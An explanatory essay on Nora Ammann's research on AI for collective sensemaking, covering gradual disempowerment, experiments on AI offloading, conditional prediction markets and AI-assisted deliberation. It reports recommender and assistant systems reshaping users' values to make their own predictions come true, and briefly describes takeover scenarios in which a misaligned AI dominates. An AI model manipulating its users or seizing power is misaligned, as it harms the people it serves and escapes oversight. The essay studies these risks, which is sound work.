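# Nora Ammann on AI for epistemics and collective sensemaking

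## Ammann's work and the case for better collective reasoning

Nora Ammann is an AI safety researcher who directs Safeguarded AI, a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk science and technology. She co-founded the research organisation PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, and co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment", a 2025 paper on how people could gradually lose influence over their societies as AI replaces human participation. In this work, Ammann repeatedly makes the point that the arrival of very capable AI will go better if people and institutions can still work out what is happening and act on it together. AI could weaken that ability, but Ammann thinks people could also use AI to strengthen it, and that they should start early.

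*Epistemics* means how people and institutions form, check and revise beliefs. Suppose a city on a river has to decide whether to raise its flood walls. Its epistemics include hydrologists estimating how often the river will top the present walls, engineers pricing the alternatives, a local journalist discovering that the survey left out a district, and everyone comparing the estimates with the water marks after the next storm.

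Even if the hydrologists do excellent work, the city may make no progress, because half the council distrusts their report and most residents have never seen it. *Collective sensemaking* is the process by which a group reaches a shared understanding of its situation that it can act on. Residents, councillors and insurers can still disagree about the wall, as long as they roughly agree on which streets are at risk and what each option would cost. *AI for epistemics* means AI tools built to help people find out what is true, forecast, deliberate and decide. The city might use a model to estimate the damage under each proposed wall height, or to sort thousands of residents' letters into the few real disagreements among them.

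The phrase "AI for epistemics" comes from other writers. The 2024 essay *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* is from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. It starts from the prospect of AI that can automate almost all economically relevant tasks. Such AI would change how people discover facts, do research, make forecasts and spread information, whether or not anyone planned for it. Ammann uses slightly different terms, "epistemic infrastructure" and "collective sense-making", usually alongside coordination, meaning people's ability to reach and keep agreements.

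### From PIBBSS to ARIA

Ammann came to AI from outside computer science. An early profile, the Foresight Institute's *Nora Ammann*, gives her research background as complex systems studies, philosophy of science and political philosophy, and mentions work on a theory of value and on where governance and technical questions meet. Her mentor profile for MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, also lists a period as research manager at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and an affiliation with the Alignment of Complex Systems research group at Charles University in Prague.

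PIBBSS, which stood for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, grew out of what Ammann calls the epistemic access problem. Ammann explained the problem in *What Biological & Social Systems Can Teach us About AI*, an interview that Nathan Labenz, host of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, recorded after a grant round in autumn 2023. Science normally advances by testing hypotheses against what people can observe. Engineers try something, watch it fail and try something slightly different. Ammann described this as the core of "our collective societal sense making knowledge building machinery". The process breaks down for future AI because the most worrying systems do not exist yet, and trial and error with them could do serious harm once they do.

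Researchers have found several ways around it, each resting on an assumption. Most technical safety researchers assume that future systems will resemble today's in the ways that matter, so lessons learned now will carry over. More theoretical researchers imagine an idealised rational agent and work out what it would do, such as seek power whatever its goals. PIBBSS assumes that similar principles govern intelligent behaviour wherever it occurs. If that is right, researchers can study brains, cells, ecosystems and economies today and apply some of what they learn to future AI. Ammann told Cognitive Revolution that people should be suspicious of any single analogy and more confident in conclusions that several analogies support.

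This is already a view about how a community should reason when its usual checks fail, but it relies on people from different disciplines to do the sensemaking and does not yet include AI tools to help them. In the same interview, Ammann gave a deliberately plain account of AI risk: the systems are becoming more capable, people are letting them make more consequential decisions, and nobody knows how to make them reliably do what people want. The second point is as much about a society's choices as about a model's design, and Ammann discusses it much more in later writing.

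Ammann's work at ARIA is more technical. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, she helped run the Safeguarded AI programme as a Technical Specialist from before its launch. ARIA (2026) reported in April that she had taken over as Programme Director from David "davidad" Dalrymple, who had led it for almost three years. The programme has about £60 million and aims to create mathematical tools that AI agents can use to produce software and control systems, together with proofs that these meet their specifications. The revised programme thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, appeared as the programme sharpened its focus on cybersecurity.

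ARIA's work on public deliberation belongs to Ammann's colleague Wheeler, who set out the opportunity for "deliberative scaffolding", tools and protocols to help people steer through a complicated future (Wheeler, 2025). Ammann's own programme is more loosely linked to collective reasoning. In her MATS profile, she describes her subject as claims about AI systems that outsiders can verify for themselves, and she counts coordination among many parties as part of the same field as secure chips and software.

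### What Ammann has published on the subject

The earliest relevant writing is a numbered series of essays on value change, which Ammann posted as sole author on 26 October 2023. Their titles outline the argument that some changes in what people value are legitimate and others are not, that AI systems can affect the course of such changes, and that both causing illegitimate changes and preventing legitimate ones are dangerous. The essays are more about what people want than what they believe, but any public decision involves both.

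"Gradual Disempowerment" followed on 30 January 2025. Ammann wrote it with Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and three others, so its claims belong to the group. Later that year, Ammann produced two pieces alone on neighbouring subjects. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* (Ammann, 2025), written in a personal capacity for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, is about using checks in AI hardware to build trust and limit misuse. In *Building resilience for the age of intelligence*, a talk for the Foresight Institute, Ammann asked which new technologies and institutions would help a civilisation prevent, limit, learn from and adapt to harmful events. The talk's abstract includes AI-enabled innovations among the remedies but does not mention epistemics.

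The most direct material dates from January 2026. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast *How to Avoid Two AI Catastrophes* (2026), released on 7 January, Ammann discussed a slow AI takeoff, coalitions of humans and AI systems, and bargaining with AI support. In *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, an essay on the same themes published on 19 January, Ammann names epistemic infrastructure as something to invest in early and explains what the investment would be for.

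Ammann published this essay as an early draft because time seemed short. She shares the byline with Claude Opus 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, which she credits as "thinking partner, editor, and co-drafter throughout". Ammann posted the essay, writes in it of her own expectations and defended it in the comments, so it is fair to hold her to its claims, though less fair to read much into a particular choice of word.

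Ammann does not set out a full case for AI for epistemics in any of these works. The January 2026 essay comes closest, but it is about how humanity might get through the AI transition as a whole, and better reasoning is one part of the answer. Ammann told a reader that she was still thinking about a companion piece that would map the research programme in much more detail.

### The argument in steps

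Put together, the pieces yield an argument of five steps. The note after each step marks how far Ammann has stated it.

1. Societies stay on course because people notice failures and have the power to correct them. (Reconstruction, from remarks about "collective steering".)
2. AI changes both the ability to notice and the power to correct. (Stated for the power to correct, partly reconstruction for the ability to notice.)
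3. AI tools could strengthen both. (Stated.)
4. Change will be gradual enough, and power spread widely enough, for people to build and use such tools in time. (The gradual pace and the spread of power are stated as assumptions. That they leave enough time is a hope.)
5. A safe transition therefore needs such tools as well as well-behaved models. (Nearly stated. The word "needs" is reconstruction.)

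Ammann never argues for the opening premise in this form, though it sounds like common sense. She writes about humanity's "capacity for collective steering", and her closing hope is for a world in which people understand their situation, coordinate and defend themselves well enough to keep steering. The claim that existing societies owe their stability to noticing and correcting failures goes further, since habit and luck must account for some of that stability. The value change essays add a complication. People recognise a failure by comparing what they got with what they wanted, so an influence that shifts their wants can hide a failure even from people who have their facts right. For example, if a city's residents slowly stopped caring about the low-lying districts, they would see no problem with the city's walls.

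Ammann fears two opposite outcomes. In "unilateral domination", a misaligned AI system or a small group of people using AI gets so far ahead that it can impose its will on everyone else. In "competitive erosion", nobody wins. Companies and states hand over control to AI systems one sensible step at a time, because those that hold back fall behind, and no coalition is powerful enough to stop this. Ammann gives "Gradual Disempowerment" as an example of this second outcome. In either case, people may see what is going wrong but lack the power to correct it.

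There is less evidence that Ammann expects AI to harm the ability to notice. She lists epistemic infrastructure, such as trusted sensors and records of where information came from, alongside biosecurity and cybersecurity among the systems that society must harden against AI-related disruption. This implies a threat to epistemic infrastructure but doesn't describe it. She also warns against blind trust in AI systems that are "essentially aligned", meaning that they broadly pursue what their users intend. Such systems can still make mistakes, misread an ambiguous instruction or be sabotaged, and people who have stopped checking will not notice.

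Ammann's reasons for thinking AI could help come from economics. Ronald Coase's work on transaction costs, the frictions that get in the way of agreements, is the starting point, and Ammann credits Seb Krier of Google DeepMind with applying the idea to AI. Many deals would leave at least one party better off and nobody worse off, yet never happen, because making them costs more than they would yield. Suppose the city could avoid a higher wall by paying farmers upstream to let their fields flood in wet winters. Four kinds of cost stand in the way:

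- Information: nobody knows how much water the fields would hold.
- Deliberation: the farmers have not worked out what payment would make the loss worth it to them, and the city has not decided how much risk it will accept.
- Bargaining: each farm may hold out for a better price than its neighbours.
- Monitoring and enforcement: the city has no way to be sure that the farmers will open the gates when the river rises.

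Ammann thinks AI could lower all of these costs, partly because an AI system acting for a farmer or a council could put far more effort than any human negotiator into understanding its client's interests and looking for agreements. Strictly speaking, only the costs of information and deliberation are about epistemics, while the other two are about coordination. Ammann's case is therefore broader than the phrase "AI for epistemics" suggests. This makes it much more plausible, because a city can know exactly how high the river will rise and still fail to build flood defences. When a commenter complained that some versions of the idea seem to require waiting for AI that matches people at everything, Ammann replied that this was not her view.

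Ammann hedges the premise about pace more openly than the others. She expects AI to improve quickly but without a sudden leap for at least a handful more years, and no company, state or AI system to dominate all others in that time. She concedes that if a sudden leap does come soon, the story "may not help much; we'd need something else".

Ammann writes that "early investments in epistemic and coordination infrastructure are key", which is a weaker claim than calling them necessary. Her reason is that this infrastructure makes agreements possible, and parties can use those agreements to fund public goods such as resilience. She also writes that alignment alone is not sufficient, but there she is asking why AI systems more powerful than any human would cooperate at all. Her further reasons are the gains from trade and the losses an attacker would face against a well-defended coalition. In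 her argument, better collective reasoning helps make such a coalition possible.

Ammann's argument depends on alignment more than it may first appear. She thinks existing methods can produce powerful AI systems that are essentially aligned, and she wants such systems in the coalition as allies. A reader who doubts those methods has less reason to accept that AI tools could strengthen anyone's judgment, because the tools would run on models built with them. Her reliance on alignment also separates her from Raymond Douglas, who makes a bolder case in *'AI for societal uplift' as a path to victory*. He suggests that a society with good enough epistemics, coordination and institutions could largely eliminate the extinction risks it creates for itself, and offers this as an alternative to aiming for aligned superintelligence. Ammann allows that a strong coalition might still lose to an opponent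 with a decisive strategic advantage.

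## How AI could weaken human judgment and influence

### Predictions that change the person

Ammann's earliest account of the danger, in the 2023 essays on value change, starts with how an individual's values change. In Ammann's view, people's values can change throughout their lives, often for the better. Ammann judges a change by how it came about. It is *legitimate* if the person could steer and correct it along the way, and *illegitimate* if something seriously impeded that ability. In one essay, David falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects that he is missing something. If he keeps listening out of curiosity, and could stop whenever he liked, his later love of jazz is legitimate. It would be illegitimate if someone had produced it by quietly controlling what he could hear.

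In *Risks from causing illegitimate value change*, Ammann argues that recommender systems already cause changes of the second kind. A recommender predicts what people will choose, but it also controls what they see, so its predictions can alter their choices. Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025), in *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, call systems *performative* when their predictions steer the world towards particular outcomes. Ammann borrows a related measure, "performative power", from Hardt and colleagues (2022). It measures how much a firm can change the behaviour of the people who use its platform. A firm with little performative power can only learn from past data to improve its predictions, while a firm with a lot can also make them more accurate by changing its users.

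Some invented numbers, which are not Ammann's, show how this works. Suppose a recommender estimates that cookery makes up a proportion p of someone's interests, and fills the same proportion of their feed with it. Seeing the videos changes the person, whose interest becomes

p' = 0.1 + 0.85p

The recommender starts with a correct estimate of 0.50. After one round the person's interest is 0.525, so the estimate is slightly too low. The recommender updates, shows a little more cookery, and interest rises to about 0.546. Each round closes 15% of the remaining distance to 0.1/0.15, or about 0.67. Once interest reaches that level, the prediction is exactly right and stays right, but only because the person has changed. A firm that knew the rule could show cookery two-thirds of the time from the start and be right after a single round. The rule also makes people more alike, so users who begin at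 0.2 and 0.9 are at about 0.57 and 0.71 after ten rounds.

Ammann counts such changes as illegitimate because users play no meaningful part in them, and because the order in which a platform presents options makes it harder for users to correct course. She expects AI assistants to have the same effect over more of people's lives. An assistant has to predict what its user wants, which is easier if the user wants simpler things. In Ammann's example, it might narrow someone's tastes until they always ask for a burger and fries, even if nobody intended it to.

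A commenter on the essay objected that most recommenders look only one step ahead, picking the item a person is most likely to click on now. Clickbait can get that click while making the person's later behaviour harder to predict. Where tastes do converge, it may be an accident. The commenter was more worried about systems trained to do well over many interactions, because they can score higher by changing the user, even if the designer means well. Ammann largely agreed, and conceded that the pressure towards predictability comes from prediction combined with the commercial incentives of the firms that use it. The concession also matters for the cookery example, which assumes that exposure breeds interest. If people tired of the topic, their interest would drift elsewhere.

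Ammann also describes an opposite danger, in which AI prevents people from changing their minds when they should. Someone who reads job applications by hand may discover, halfway through the pile, that the firm needs a quality nobody put in the advertisement. An AI system that ranks the applications by the firm's written criteria will find good matches more efficiently, but it will ignore everything else, so the firm never learns that it needs this quality. Ammann uses the term "error metabolism" for the ability to notice that a first attempt was wrong and improve on it.

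AI can influence what people believe as well as what they want. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), discuss people who hold a belief mainly because an AI system endorsed it. These beliefs vary in how much they affect the rest of a person's thinking. Someone who asks an assistant which shop to use risks a bad purchase, but asking which newspapers to trust can affect how they interpret the news from then on.

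### When societies stop depending on people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which Ammann co-wrote, make a similar argument about whole societies. They call a system such as an economy or a state "aligned" to the degree that it produces what people want, so a society can be misaligned even if every AI model in it does as its user asks. They make six claims:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees this.
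2. People keep these systems aligned on purpose, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems need human labour and thought.
3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively.
5. Misalignment in one system makes the others worse.
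6. If enough systems drift away together, people lose the power to affect what happens to them, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

Much of the argument rests on the influence that people have without trying. States that live on oil revenue, for example, need their citizens' taxes less and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues think that AI could similarly make culture less dependent on people. They treat ideas, practices and values as variants that compete to spread. Until now every variant has needed human hosts, which limits the damage it can do, because a practice that ruins its community usually disappears with it. An ideology that AI systems could write, spread and preserve among themselves would not have this limit. It could thrive because models reproduce it easily, regardless of its effect on people.

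The paper's early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text became training data for later models. Models from other companies now adopt the persona after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, according to the paper. It is also an imperfect example because it still depended on people to spread it, which they did largely because they found it fascinating.

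A second worry is that AI could develop new ways to manipulate people faster than societies learn to resist them. Societies have slowly and painfully learned to recognise spam, online radicalisation and addictive social media, and Kulveit and colleagues call such learned defences cultural "antibodies". AI could generate and test new messages much faster than people can, and might find a more gripping conspiracy theory or a better way to exploit a common bias.

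People may also come to rely on AI systems to choose, explain and write their news. This has already begun, and *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 9% of US news articles were at least partly written by AI. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people would have less say over where the wider culture goes, though they don't think a culture full of AI intermediaries is obviously bad in itself. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some ways more vibrant than ever but remain marginal within the states around them.

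Law and government could become harder to criticise. Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law means. Citizens can question a human official, but the reasoning behind an AI-assisted decision may be too complex for them to follow, and anyone reviewing it may need more AI. In the city with the flood walls, residents might still vote on the plans, but they would struggle to independently check the damage estimates, the legal advice or the newspaper's summary of both if similar models had produced all three.

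Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state can't be relied on to keep one another in line, because each can influence the others for harm as easily as for good. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape government policy and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing people with AI could do the same, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that most of the largest social media sites already belong to companies with heavy investments in frontier AI.

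Attempts to fix one system can also weaken another. If a state taxes AI profits and pays its citizens an income, it protects their spending power. But the citizens then depend on the state for money, and the state no longer needs their taxes. If the state regulates AI-made media to protect people from manipulation, it gains power over how they understand the world, including how they judge the state.

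A decline in the public's judgment is harder to notice than the loss of a job, because noticing it requires good judgment. The usual warning signs might also be missing, since in the milder version of the scenario the economy grows, crime falls and public services improve. Kulveit and colleagues add that many social systems have no outside reference point for measuring how well they serve people. Individual skills are easier to check, because researchers can take the AI away and see how people manage.

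### Evidence from experiments

*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on three ways AI could damage a society's ability to form accurate beliefs and reason well. The first is persuasion and manipulation. The second is *cognitive offloading*, in which people leave their thinking to a tool. The third is feedback loops, in which people and AI systems learn from one another's output and draw on an ever narrower range of ideas. Yang and colleagues expect the three to amplify one another. For instance, people who are out of practice at checking claims may be easier to mislead.

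Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested offloading in three randomised trials with 1,222 people in the US. In the second trial, which has the cleanest design, participants first solved three easy fraction problems alone. About half then did 11 more with help from GPT-5, which had the solutions and would give them on request, while the others worked without it. Then the researchers removed the assistant and gave everyone the same three problems. The other two trials were similar, though one used reading comprehension questions.

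| Trial | People analysed | Solved without AI (AI group / control) | Effect size (Cohen's d) | Skipped (AI group / control) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | −0.45 | 20% / 11% |
| 2: fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% / 77% | −0.20 | 10% / 7% |
| 3: reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | −0.42 | 8% / 1% |

Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, and by convention 0.2 is small. The first trial's estimate of the effect is probably too high. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people in the AI group could reach three by copying answers. The exclusions therefore removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only six of the 191 in the AI group, which left more weak participants among the AI users. In the second trial, the researchers based exclusions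 on the pretest, and the effect shrank by more than half. The difference in skipping, their measure of persistence, was no longer statistically significant.

How people used the assistant seems to matter. In the second trial, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and these people later solved 65% of the problems without it. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The groups had similar pretest scores, but people chose how to use the assistant, so the comparison can't show that asking for answers caused the decline.

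The simplest explanation for the main result is lost practice, since the control group had just worked through 11 problems and many of the AI users hadn't. Liu and colleagues suspect that quick answers may also change people's sense of how long a task should take, so that working alone feels harder and they turn to AI again. They present their findings as evidence for gradual disempowerment, which is a large extrapolation from a session of about 15 minutes, with a test straight afterwards and no reward for correct answers. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether the effect lasts or builds up with daily use.

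Evidence on persuasion is harder to interpret. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites work by Bai and colleagues (2025) in which dialogues with AI changed voters' preferences on contested issues, and Marchal and colleagues point to several other studies of models' effects on political beliefs. These results make manipulation a realistic worry, but good arguments also change minds, so a shift in opinion doesn't by itself show that anyone's judgment got worse. To show that, an experiment would have to test whether people's beliefs became less accurate, or whether the AI could persuade them just as easily of something false. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* also raises the problem that people who agree because AI persuaded them may miss the civic learning that makes an agreement worth having.

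Feedback loops act on groups, so a study of individuals can miss them. Doshi and Hauser (2024), whom Liu and colleagues cite, found that generative AI made individual people's work more creative but also made the works more similar to one another. The loss of diversity appeared only when the researchers compared the writers with one another. Ammann's essay cites a similar pattern in recommender systems, which tend to favour items that are already popular. Neither finding is about political or scientific beliefs. But if beliefs converged in the same way, collective sensemaking would suffer, because people can't catch one another's mistakes if they all make the same ones. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) lists such homogenisation among the ways AI could make institutions worse at registering what the public thinks and responding to it.

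### Whether people would resist

Even if all three mechanisms are real, showing that they lead to permanent disempowerment requires a theory of how societies respond. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that the gradual scenarios described by Kulveit and colleagues and by Atoosa Kasirzadeh have a poor one. According to Jedlička, both describe only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out feedback that would slow or reverse the process, so the societies they depict slide towards catastrophe with little meaningful opposition.

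History suggests that people would resist more strongly. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, US screenwriters went on strike partly over AI. Jedlička expects further resistance from skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier displaced workers. An "AI-loyalist" bloc of people whose livelihoods depend on the technology would oppose this resistance. Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues put it, because the United States, the European Union and China have different institutions and are adopting AI at different speeds and under different rules.

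Jedlička's most original point is that a widely believed forecast of disempowerment could provoke enough opposition to prevent it, because people act on what they believe is coming. This is performative prediction again, except that the forecast can make itself false. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a break in social life caused by people's expectations of advanced AI, possibly before the technology arrives.

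Kulveit and colleagues' paper predates this critique but contains much of a reply. They ask whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it, and answer "Not necessarily". One reason is what Ammann calls competitive erosion, which also affects countries. If some countries gave up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the strongest economies might end up being those where people have the least influence. On this view, differences between countries offer little protection. The reply is weaker if countries can agree on common limits, or if AI brings less of an advantage than they assume.

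Strikes and protests work largely because employers and governments need people. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to reduce that need and to help states predict and suppress unrest. Jedlička thinks they pass over the possibility of revolt too quickly, but concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived and that a failed uprising can strengthen those in power for decades. Jedlička also concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out.

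Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing. Resistance has its best chance while the economy and the state still need people, and they may no longer need them by the time the harm is obvious. Resistance also has to target the right cause. Jedlička remarks that the political reaction to layoffs depends less on their actual cause than on who or what the public holds responsible. If the public blames the wrong cause, it could force real changes that don't address its own loss of influence.

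## Tools for forecasting, deliberation and representation

People can push back against a loss of influence only if they can see it happening and agree on a response. Kulveit and colleagues list tools that might help, though they concede nobody has a plausible concrete plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Their paper gives most of the tools only a line or two. Ammann co-wrote the list, but other researchers have produced most of the detailed designs.

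| Proposal | What goes in | What comes out | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures of influence | Records of who decides, spends and creates | Indicators of human and AI influence | Regulators, legislators, voters |
| Forecasting tools | Evidence and a precise question | A probability, sometimes for each possible decision | Whoever makes the decision |
| Understandable outputs | AI-written laws, software, analysis and claims | Explanations and sources that people can check | Readers and auditors |
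| Bargaining tools | Each party's priorities | Possible deals | The parties |
| Democratic processes | Participants' opinions and criticisms | A shared statement or recommendation | The public body responsible |
| AI delegates | One person's views | Opinions, votes or offers in that person's name | The group making the decision |

### Measuring human influence

For the economy, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, along with how much money AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they would measure how much popular content people still make. Their political indicators include the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether citizens can understand it. They also want early warning of feedback between the economy, culture and politics, for instance by tracking AI's role in lobbying.

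A statistics office could start collecting some of this now, but the numbers would be hard to interpret. Laws can become more complex for reasons unrelated to AI. If a model drafts the city's flood plan and the councillors approve it unchanged, a count of who makes the decisions would show full human control. Counting how often councillors amend such plans would be more informative, but a low number could mean either that they have stopped thinking or that the plans are good. Kulveit and colleagues leave open how to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence.

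### Forecasts and conditional markets

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on some kinds of questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared teams of professional forecasters and bots on Metaculus, a forecasting platform with which Ammann's co-author Deger Turan is affiliated. The ten professionals scored 0.26 points per question higher than the ten best bots, a statistical tie (p = 0.935). The professionals' lead had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. The top four individual forecasters were still human. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12.08 points, so choosing good bots matters more than using many.

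The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result against people with exceptional forecasting records. But on some of the benchmark's questions, forecasters can see the current prediction market price. According to *The copier line*, 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the price they saw, and none demonstrably beat it. A bot could therefore do well by staying close to the market price, but this wouldn't help a city that wants a forecast about a new policy with no prediction market.

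Forecasts are also more useful to the public when people can see the reasoning. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) gives probabilities and explanations from three AI forecasting systems, alongside probabilities from experts and the Metaculus community.

A council choosing between policies needs a *conditional forecast*, an estimate of how likely an outcome is if a particular event or decision occurs. Kulveit and colleagues suggest conditional prediction markets as one source. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 if the outcome happens, and they get their money back if the condition isn't met. If a contract on flooding trades at 30 cents, the market's estimate is a 30% chance of flooding if the condition is met.

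These prices are easy to misread. Suppose the city can put up temporary flood barriers each winter, and one winter in five is dangerous. The chances of a serious flood are:

| | Dangerous winter | Calm winter |
|---|---|---|
| With barriers | 30% | 5% |
| Without barriers | 40% | 5% |

The council uses the barriers only in dangerous winters. Traders know this, but they bet before anyone knows what kind of winter is coming. The market therefore shows a 30% chance of flooding with barriers and 5% without. A councillor comparing the two would conclude that barriers raise the risk by 25 percentage points, when they lower it by 10 in the winters when the council uses them. The prices are accurate, but the gap between them mostly reflects the difference between dangerous and calm winters.

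Random assignment would repair this. Suppose the council picks one winter in ten by lottery, tosses a coin in those winters to decide whether to use the barriers, and refunds all bets on the other nine. Barriers are now equally likely in both kinds of winter, so the prices become:

- With barriers: 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%
- Without barriers: 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 5% = 12%

The market now correctly shows that barriers help. The 2-point gap is the 10-point benefit in dangerous winters averaged over all winters. But the city goes without barriers in 5% of dangerous winters, which raises the average risk in those winters from 30% to 30.5%. Traders also get refunds nine times out of ten, so they have less reason to do careful research.

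In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argues that conditional markets reveal correlations, while decisions require knowledge of causes. Promising to follow the market doesn't solve the problem. Dynomight imagines a market on whether two coins will land heads, in which the organisers will flip whichever coin has the higher price and refund bets on the other. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Coin A is more likely to land heads on a single flip, but a trader should pay more for coin B. If others discover that B always lands tails, its price will fall and the trader will get a refund, but if they discover that it always lands heads, the trader will win.

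Someone then ran a real market on these coins, with the truth about coin B due to be revealed a day before the market closed. Traders priced B far above A, as Dynomight had predicted. The economist Robin Hanson, who proposed using such markets to govern under the name "futarchy", accepts this result. He replies in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that the bias appears only when new information arrives after traders set a price and someone then uses that information to decide. His remedies are to trade just before the decision and to let people with inside information take part.

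For the flood barriers, this would mean opening the market after the hydrologists have published their winter outlook. But if everyone knows that a dangerous winter is coming, they also know that the barriers will go up. The contract for a winter without barriers would then never pay out, so its price would mean little. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson proposes randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that would otherwise go ahead. In a winter known to be dangerous, only this lottery could keep the barriers in storage, so the two contracts should trade at 30 and 40 cents. Trading would still have to wait for the outlook. Before it, the price without barriers would be only about 5.4 cents, because most winters without barriers would be calm and only a few would be dangerous ones picked by the lottery.

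Dynomight still wants more conditional markets, but thinks decision-makers should treat them like any other observational statistics. Randomisation suits decisions that come up often and are easy to reverse, such as whether to use the barriers. It is much less suitable for deciding whether AI systems should run a country's courts, which is closer to the kind of decision that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

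### Outputs that people can check

Kulveit and colleagues would require AI systems or their outputs to be understandable enough for people to navigate law, institutions and science themselves. The approach in Ammann's programme thesis for ARIA is meant to reduce how much people need to understand. A computer would check the proof that AI-written software meets its specification, so people could concentrate on the specification and its assumptions, using tools that find edge cases and counterexamples. Their review would still be crucial. If the specification for a city's flood controls omitted a district, even a correct proof wouldn't protect the people who live there.

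Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes five tools for judging public claims, one of which is "community notes for everything". On the social network X, users can add a correction to a misleading post, and the correction appears if readers across the political spectrum find it helpful. Forethought suggests extending this to the whole internet. AI systems would write the notes, and a classifier would predict which ones a broad range of readers would find helpful, so that notes could appear before a false claim spreads. Forethought estimates the cost at roughly 1 to 10 cents per post, which is trivial for anything with thousands of readers. But readers' approval is only a proxy for truth, so an accurate note may never appear if one political side refuses to accept it.

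Another of Forethought's designs, *provenance tracing*, would show where a claim came from. The software would split a document into claims, follow each one back through its citations to the original data or judgement, and rate every link in the chain. It would also look for circular citations. In the city, it might reveal that the engineers' damage estimate, the legal advice and the newspaper report all relied on the same model's output. Forethought sees no obvious technical barrier to building this, but warns that errors could accumulate. For example, if a model traces each link correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get a chain of five links right only about 77% of the time.

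### Tools for bargaining

Even people who agree on the facts may need help to reach a deal. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) gave people in a dispute an AI mediator, a novice human mediator or no mediator. The AI reduced negative emotion significantly more than the human mediators did. It also sent more messages suggesting trade-offs, in which each side gives way on what matters less to it. For instance, a farmer might care most about when the fields flood, and the city about how much water they hold. AI mediation may also have led to better deals for both sides when the dispute left room for them, but this result was only marginally significant. Because the human mediators were novices, the study doesn't show that AI can replace a professional mediator.

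Even the best mediator will leave some differences unresolved. For these cases, Ammann's ARIA thesis calls for "quantitative bargaining solutions", rules that combine the parties' preferences into a decision. The best-known rule, from the mathematician John Nash, multiplies the parties' gains relative to having no deal and picks the option with the highest product. Suppose three versions of the flooding agreement would give the city and the farmers gains of 8 and 1, 5 and 4, or 3 and 5. The products are 8, 20 and 15, so the rule picks the second version. The calculation is easy, but the parties may not know their own preferences well and may have reason to misreport them. The thesis specifically calls for methods that work with partial or uncertain information.

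### Deliberation with AI help

The best-known experiment on AI-assisted deliberation is the 2024 test of the "Habermas Machine". Participants wrote down their opinions, the AI system drafted a group statement, and the system revised the draft after participants criticised it. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* that the system was better than human mediators at finding common ground, and that groups were less divided afterwards. Revised statements won more approval than first drafts, even after the researchers accounted for the extra time and effort participants had put in. The main results also held in a demographically representative UK sample.

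Alsobay (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, tested whether facilitators help groups make better decisions, rather than just agree. The experiment put 1,475 people into 281 groups, each of which had to choose the best city for a sporting event. Members held different pieces of information, so a group could identify the best city only by pooling what its members knew. An AI facilitator got people to share more, mainly by drawing in those who were contributing least. But neither AI nor human facilitators significantly changed the final decisions, apparently because the groups still didn't share enough.

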